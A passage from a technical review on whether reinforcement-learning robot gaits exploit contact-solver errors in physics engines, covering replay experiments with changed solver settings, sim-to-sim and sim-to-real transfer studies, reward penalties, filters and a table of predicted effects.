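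| Regularized convex relaxation, MuJoCo (Acosta and colleagues) | tossed cube | best-fitting friction too high | 0.22 instead of 0.18 |

### Errors that no optimizer has searched for

All of these scenes use passive objects, random torques or controllers fixed in advance. They measure an engine's errors but don't test whether an optimizer would find those errors and turn them into a gait. Even a tiny error can add up when a gait repeats it. At a 2 ms step with exact contact laws, the shuffling block gains 5.7 micrometres of false travel per cycle. At that rate, it would take about 9.5 seconds to accumulate 13.5 mm, the average position error of the best engine in the cube tosses.

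Tsounis and colleagues came closest to comparing trained gaits when they trained BDX in Kamino with the learning setup and rewards from earlier work in PhysX. The policy performed about as well as the original controllers, but they did not compare step frequencies or foot slip. Ten training runs of their DR Legs policy with different random seeds all converged to the same gait. This does not show whether the solver affects vibration, because the reward prescribed a one-second gait cycle and penalized abrupt changes of command, so a vibrating gait would have scored badly under any solver.

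None of the studies compared here trained the same task under several solvers and measured the frequency of the resulting gaits.

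## Experiments that change the solver, the reward or the robot

Engine comparisons measure the size of an error but don't show whether a given gait depends on it. Testing that requires changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the distance the robot travels changes.

The most careful experiment of this kind comes from robot manipulation. Zhou and colleagues, whose audit found the can that left its basket at 22 m/s, built a plugin called SIMUGUARD. It records every physics step of an episode, replays the episode exactly, and then replays it with one solver setting changed. They studied objects that the simulator threw out of containers, but most of the design applies to gaits too.

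### Replay with one setting changed

To replay an episode, SIMUGUARD rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded joint commands and forces from the first step. It cannot start partway through because PhysX does not restore its internal contact data, so a restored state drifts from the recording by millimetres to centimetres. In MuJoCo, the plugin also has to restore the solver's recorded warm start wherever benchmark code had altered it. All 400 episodes of one benchmark matched their recordings bit for bit with the recorded warm start, but none of 33 did without it. If the unchanged replay is exact, any difference in a changed replay must come from the change.

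Changing a setting from the first step also turned failures without an ejection into successes, presumably because small early differences altered the grasp. The researchers therefore made the change 0.1 s before the first ejection. On the can task, 21 failures contained an ejection.

| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping bodies separate at 1 m/s at most | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
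| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

The speeds also include episodes that succeeded despite an ejection. Only the first change kept the can slow, although all three seem to help if judged by successes alone. As a control, the researchers applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an ejection, and no outcome changed.

They traced the ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. The distance calculation uses this threshold to discard small triangles as degenerate, so it can report an overlap of about 2 cm between a can and a thin wall that are not touching. A smaller threshold, taken from a later version, removed the false contacts. Exact replay no longer worked with the smaller threshold, because the threshold also affects ordinary contacts, and the can's path diverged from the recorded one thousands of steps before the ejection.

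The researchers therefore ran new episodes in which the policy could react. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes in the repaired engine, compared with 89 in the released one, and the number of episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to 0. The gain in successes could be due to chance. On the 83 starting scenes that both sets shared, 8 episodes succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one (two-sided sign test, p = 0.11). A second policy, HyVLA, gives better evidence of a gain, with successes rising from 179 of 200 episodes before the repair to 196 of 200 after it.

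Replaying the recorded actions from an earlier set of 260 episodes, this time with the separation limit, raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. Of 40 failures with an ejection, 21 became successes, but 10 of 19 successes with an ejection became failures because the recorded actions were a response to an object that had jumped.

### How to replay a vibrating gait

To test a gait, the experimenter would record the seed, the solver's starting values and the joint torques at every physics step, then check that an unchanged replay matches the original run exactly. Once the gait has settled, the experimenter would switch the replay to the new setting and compare the distance covered over the next few cycles with the original run's.

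The recording should hold torques rather than joint targets, because a servo following joint targets would compute new torques when the motion changed. If the time step is halved, each recorded torque has to act for two steps. Otherwise the torque pattern repeats at twice its original frequency, and the test changes both the time step and the frequency.

A legged robot driven by recorded torques would soon tip over, but a few cycles are enough because an exact replay has no noise. With the same forces, shortening the time step from 2 ms to 1 ms reduces the travel of the shuffling block in the earlier example from 16 to 12 micrometres in the first cycle.

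A real engine is more complicated than the block example. Fixing the torques does not fix the load on the feet, because that load depends on the contact solution. Shortening the time step changes the timing of friction, but it also speeds up overlap removal in an engine that removes a set fraction per step, and it gives a warm-started solver more sweeps per simulated second. A useful control is to apply the same change to an ordinary walk of the same robot. If the walk slows as much as the vibrating gait, the change has probably disturbed contact in general. Zhou and colleagues had this problem when they kept their separation limit on for whole episodes, and LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 90% to 50% on one task that had few ejections.

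Letting the policy react instead tests whether it still does its job in the changed engine. Suppose a controller holds the block at 4 mm/s, which takes a push of 5 N with a 2 ms step and 6.3 N with a 1 ms step. The controller pushes harder at the shorter step, so the speed stays the same and the solver error shows up only in the effort. Conversely, a robot may fall over because the new engine gives its policy unfamiliar sensor readings, even though the gait never relied on an error.

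A third experiment is to retrain from scratch and see whether the search finds a vibrating gait again. The new gait may exploit a different error, so this experiment provides little evidence about the old one.

### Trained policies in another engine

Many researchers now test a policy in a second physics engine before trying it on a robot. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also changed a single contact setting in the second engine. They had trained their policy in Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX, for a Unitree B1 quadruped with an arm on its back. In MuJoCo with default settings, the robot's feet slid while it was standing still. Raising the contact setting, `impratio`, from 1 to 100 almost eliminated the sliding.

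This matches the creep formula, by which raising `impratio` a hundredfold should cut creep by about the same factor. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to unrealistic traction. That seems too harsh for a standing robot, because the setting brings the contact closer to Coulomb's law without changing the friction coefficient.

The robot's average speed error would not have revealed the sliding, because a foot creeping at a few millimetres per second is too slow to show up in it. With the arm at middle height, the error in forward speed was much larger than that, at 0.123 m/s with the default setting and 0.109 m/s with the higher one.

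The same policy had a different fault in Isaac Gym, where the body oscillated persistently in yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) at high frequency when the arm was held low. The researchers attribute this to PhysX's rigid contact impulses. The real robot did not oscillate persistently in that pose, so the simulation probably caused the oscillation, but switching engines changed the integrator and the joint model as well as the contact model. The researchers report neither the frequency of the oscillation nor how far the feet slid in MuJoCo.

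Most transfer tests are even less informative about friction. *GLoRI* (2026) describes a humanoid policy, trained in Isaac Gym, that completed 97% of its training motions and 94% of new ones in MuJoCo. The policy follows targets fixed in the room, so it can correct small slips as it goes, but its body was still about 4 cm from them on average. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports policies that kept walking in MuJoCo after the contact time constant rose to 0.1 s, five times the default. That makes creep about five times faster at a given depth. The same test also roughened the terrain and altered the feet, so it cannot isolate the effect of contact.

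A gait can fail to transfer between simulators for reasons unrelated to contact. *SKooP* (2026) reports that Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, which causes failure in MuJoCo. With a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg·m² in MuJoCo, none of the reported runs failed. It therefore makes sense to match rotor inertia before testing a rapid gait in a second engine.

### Trained policies on real robots

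A real floor has no contact solver, so a gait that covers the same distance there did not need a solver error. In the most relevant case, *DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 45 kg quadruped in RaiSim on floors with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. The reward function did not prescribe a gait and gave no reward for lifting the feet. In simulation, the policies swung or slid the robot's feet forwards. One of these policies then walked on the real robot without further training.

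Sliding feet in a low-friction simulation therefore do not prove an exploit, even in an engine that distorts the direction of friction. The case is weaker evidence about vibration. The policy issued 40 actions per second, so its commands could oscillate at no more than 20 Hz, and each half cycle at that rate spans 25 physics steps of 1 ms. The cost function also penalized joint acceleration and changes in action. The hardware evidence for this policy consists of snapshots and estimated foot contacts, with no slip measurement to compare with the simulation.

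The researchers trained a different policy to trot at friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0, then tested it on a slippery surface coated with boric acid, where they measured a coefficient of about 0.25. The robot's feet slipped and its body rolled and pitched, but it recovered.

*DiffContact* also varies the search method. Its policies learn from derivatives calculated through the simulator, and it compares three ways of calculating them while keeping the simulated physics and the score the same. Policies without a prescribed gait fell in nearly every run when the derivatives of the contact laws were exact or when only the normal law was smoothed. They learned to walk when the friction law was smoothed as well. The gaits that appear therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the engine, and one algorithm may easily find an error that another never finds.

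Motors can cause trouble that looks like a contact problem. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied static friction in the joints, rather than at the feet, of Saturn Lite, a 32 kg robot with six legs. Its motors have waterproof seals, and friction in the tested joint was about 0.44 N·m, or 1% of the joint's maximum torque, compared with 0.13% in a common quadruped. Removing the seals reduced the friction by 70%.

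A policy trained without joint friction performed best in a second simulator, Webots. On the real robot, it could walk backwards but fell when walking forwards. Hu and colleagues then varied joint friction at random during training, from zero to 1.2 times its nominal value. The new policy walked steadily and climbed stairs on the robot, although it jittered and jumped in Webots. Another policy, trained with joint friction introduced in small increments, jittered so badly on the robot that it could hardly stand.

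That last policy shook on a real floor, where a contact solver could not have been producing the jitter. Joint friction also limits what a real leg can do with small, rapid torques. When the researchers included the measured friction from the start of training, the robot stayed still throughout, and they suspect that the friction filtered out the random early actions.

### Penalties on rapid or sliding motion

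Designers usually meet an ugly gait with a change to the score. The most common addition is an action-rate penalty, which *Bridging the Gap* (2026) writes as

$$r = w\,\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the current action and the weight $w$ is negative. For a policy that acts 50 times a second, a command that flips at every action costs about 500 times as much as a smooth 1 Hz wave of the same amplitude. The penalty therefore suppresses oscillation at the control rate. It does nothing directly about vibration that starts in a joint servo or at the contact, because the command may stay constant meanwhile.

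*Acrobotics* (2025) reports ablations, which remove one term from the reward and train the policy again. It describes the torque and action-rate penalties as crucial to a quadruped's success on an obstacle course. Removing a similar penalty on changes in torque had a negligible effect, possibly because its weight was a million times smaller. *A Robust Quadruped Robot with Twisting Waist for Flexible Motions* (2024) reports that a policy can fail on the robot if its motion frequency is very high or very low, and uses an action-rate term to regulate the frequency.

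A single training run is weak evidence that a smoothness reward works. In *PhySA* (2026), one run with such a reward reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%, but three repetitions reduced it by an average of only 7.2%, which was not statistically significant. In Isaac the reduction was about 2%, and weighting the smoothness reward 50 or 60 times more heavily did not increase it.

Energy terms can discourage vibrating gaits or favor them. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) reports that quadruped policies trained without an energy term moved their joints at high frequency. This motion could burn out the motors, and the policies did not transfer to the robot. With the term, foot slip and changes of action also declined during training, although neither was part of the score. Bolt and Solo, by contrast, learned their short, rapid steps under a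 score that rewarded low power and torque.

Foot-slip penalties penalize sliding directly. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the square of each foot's horizontal speed while the foot touches the ground. Squaring makes the penalty very small for slow slip. At 8 mm/s, the top speed of the shuffling block under a 5 N push, it is about 3900 times smaller than at 0.5 m/s. The paper also penalizes horizontal movement of feet near the ground, in proportion to the square root of their speed. For a foot on the ground, this second penalty is only about 8 times smaller at 8 mm/s than at 0.5 m/s, so it discourages a slow shuffle much more effectively.

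A hopping foot can move forwards without a slip penalty if it is in the air at the instant the score checks for contact. *Bridging the Gap* mostly prevents this by treating a foot as in contact if its force exceeded a threshold at any time in the recent sensor history. A score that checks foot speed every 20 ms can also miss a 250 Hz vibration entirely, as can a log with one entry per control period.

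Minimum air-time rewards discourage short steps. In *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023), each time a foot lands, the reward term adds its time in the air minus 0.5 s. A hop of 2 ms therefore adds −0.498 before weighting. A foot that never leaves the floor gets no penalty because it never lands, so shuffling scores better on this term than a series of short steps. As printed in *MARG* (2025), the term omits the landing condition, so a foot that stays down loses 0.5. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) puts large weights on both air time and foot clearance to make sure that the feet lift.

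All of these terms change which gait the search prefers, but they don't make the solver more accurate, so even a perfectly smooth policy can benefit from creep. If a penalty lowers the shuffling block's push from 20 to 5 N on level ground with a 2 ms step, its travel falls from 76 to 16 micrometres per cycle. The motion looks much calmer, but more than a third of the remaining travel is still false.

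### Filters and slower control

A low-pass filter weakens rapid changes in the commands before they reach the joints. A first-order filter with a cutoff of 10 Hz passes 98% of the amplitude at 2 Hz, 37% at 25 Hz and 4% at 250 Hz. Like the action-rate penalty, the filter does not directly affect vibration that arises in the servos or contacts.

Another option is to limit the frequency of the gait itself. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, Jia, Roche and How (2026) built joint motions for a Unitree Go2 from sine waves with a basic frequency between 1 and 5.5 Hz. This controller could still vibrate in principle, because a feedback network can shift each joint target by up to 0.15 rad either way at every 4 ms control step. With the servo gain they used, a 0.15 rad shift produces 16.5 N·m of torque. On the robot, they added guards that limit abrupt changes between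 control steps and recorded how often the guards intervened. Constant intervention would suggest that a policy depends on rapid reversals.

For comparison, they trained a network that set the joint targets directly. Its internal activity oscillated most strongly near the frequency at which the feet rose and fell, and at twice that frequency. A network that is free to choose its commands therefore does not necessarily produce vibration at the control rate.

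Slower control reduces the timing error but does not stop the block from shuffling. If the 5 N push and the load reverse every 20 ms instead of every 2 ms, the block travels 1.032 mm per cycle in simulation and 1.029 mm under exact motion. The error drops from more than half the true travel to 0.3%. The block also moves faster, at about 26 mm/s instead of 4 mm/s, provided its internal mechanism has enough room to sustain the same forces for ten times as long.

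### What each mechanism predicts

The table gives the predicted change in travel per cycle for a replay with recorded torques. The predictions come from the calculations in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on a complete robot. "Less regularization" means lower friction compliance with the same contact time constant. To change motor bandwidth, the experimenter passes the recorded torques through a model of a slower motor.

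| Source of the travel | Shorter step, same force pattern | Round cone instead of pyramid | More iterations | Less regularization | Lower motor bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solver error | little change | little change | little change | little change | falls |
| Friction averaged over a step | false part shrinks, not always steadily | little change | no fall, may rise | no clear prediction | falls |
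| Missed landings or overlap corrections | falls | little change | no fall, may rise | little change | falls, unless contact drives the bounce |
| Friction pyramid | no change | false part disappears | little change | little change | falls with foot speed |
| Solver that stops early | usually moves towards true value | little change | moves towards converged value, up or down | may get worse | error shrinks |
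| Friction limit one step late | returns to true direction | little change | changes only if sweeps update the limit | little change | may return to true direction |
| Lift-off | shrinks, but persists in MuJoCo | remains | no change | may grow | shrinks |
| Creep of a soft contact | no change | slight change | no change | falls in proportion | no change under a steady load |
| Soft contact that stops a slide slowly | no fall, may rise | slight change | no change | no fall, may rise | falls |

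The motor-bandwidth test in the last column shows whether a given robot could perform the gait, but it cannot distinguish an exploit from real vibration-driven motion. Suppose a motor follows commands only up to about 30 Hz. A commanded 5 N push that reverses every 2 ms then peaks at about 0.9 N, which is below the 1 N friction limit of the lightly loaded block, so the block stops whether or not the solver is accurate.

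Changing the solver settings separates the causes better, especially when the results of two changes are compared. If shortening the time step leaves the distance travelled unchanged and raising `impratio` tenfold cuts it to a tenth, creep is the likely cause. If neither change affects the distance but turning the robot 45 degrees away from the engine's friction axes does, the friction pyramid is the first cause to check. Halving the time step once is not enough to test its effect, as the block on the 10-degree slope showed.

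If a gait like that of Bolt and Solo persists through every solver change, the next step is to change the reward or the rotor inertia and retrain. Both the original and the changed setups then need several random seeds, as the repeated runs in *PhySA* show.
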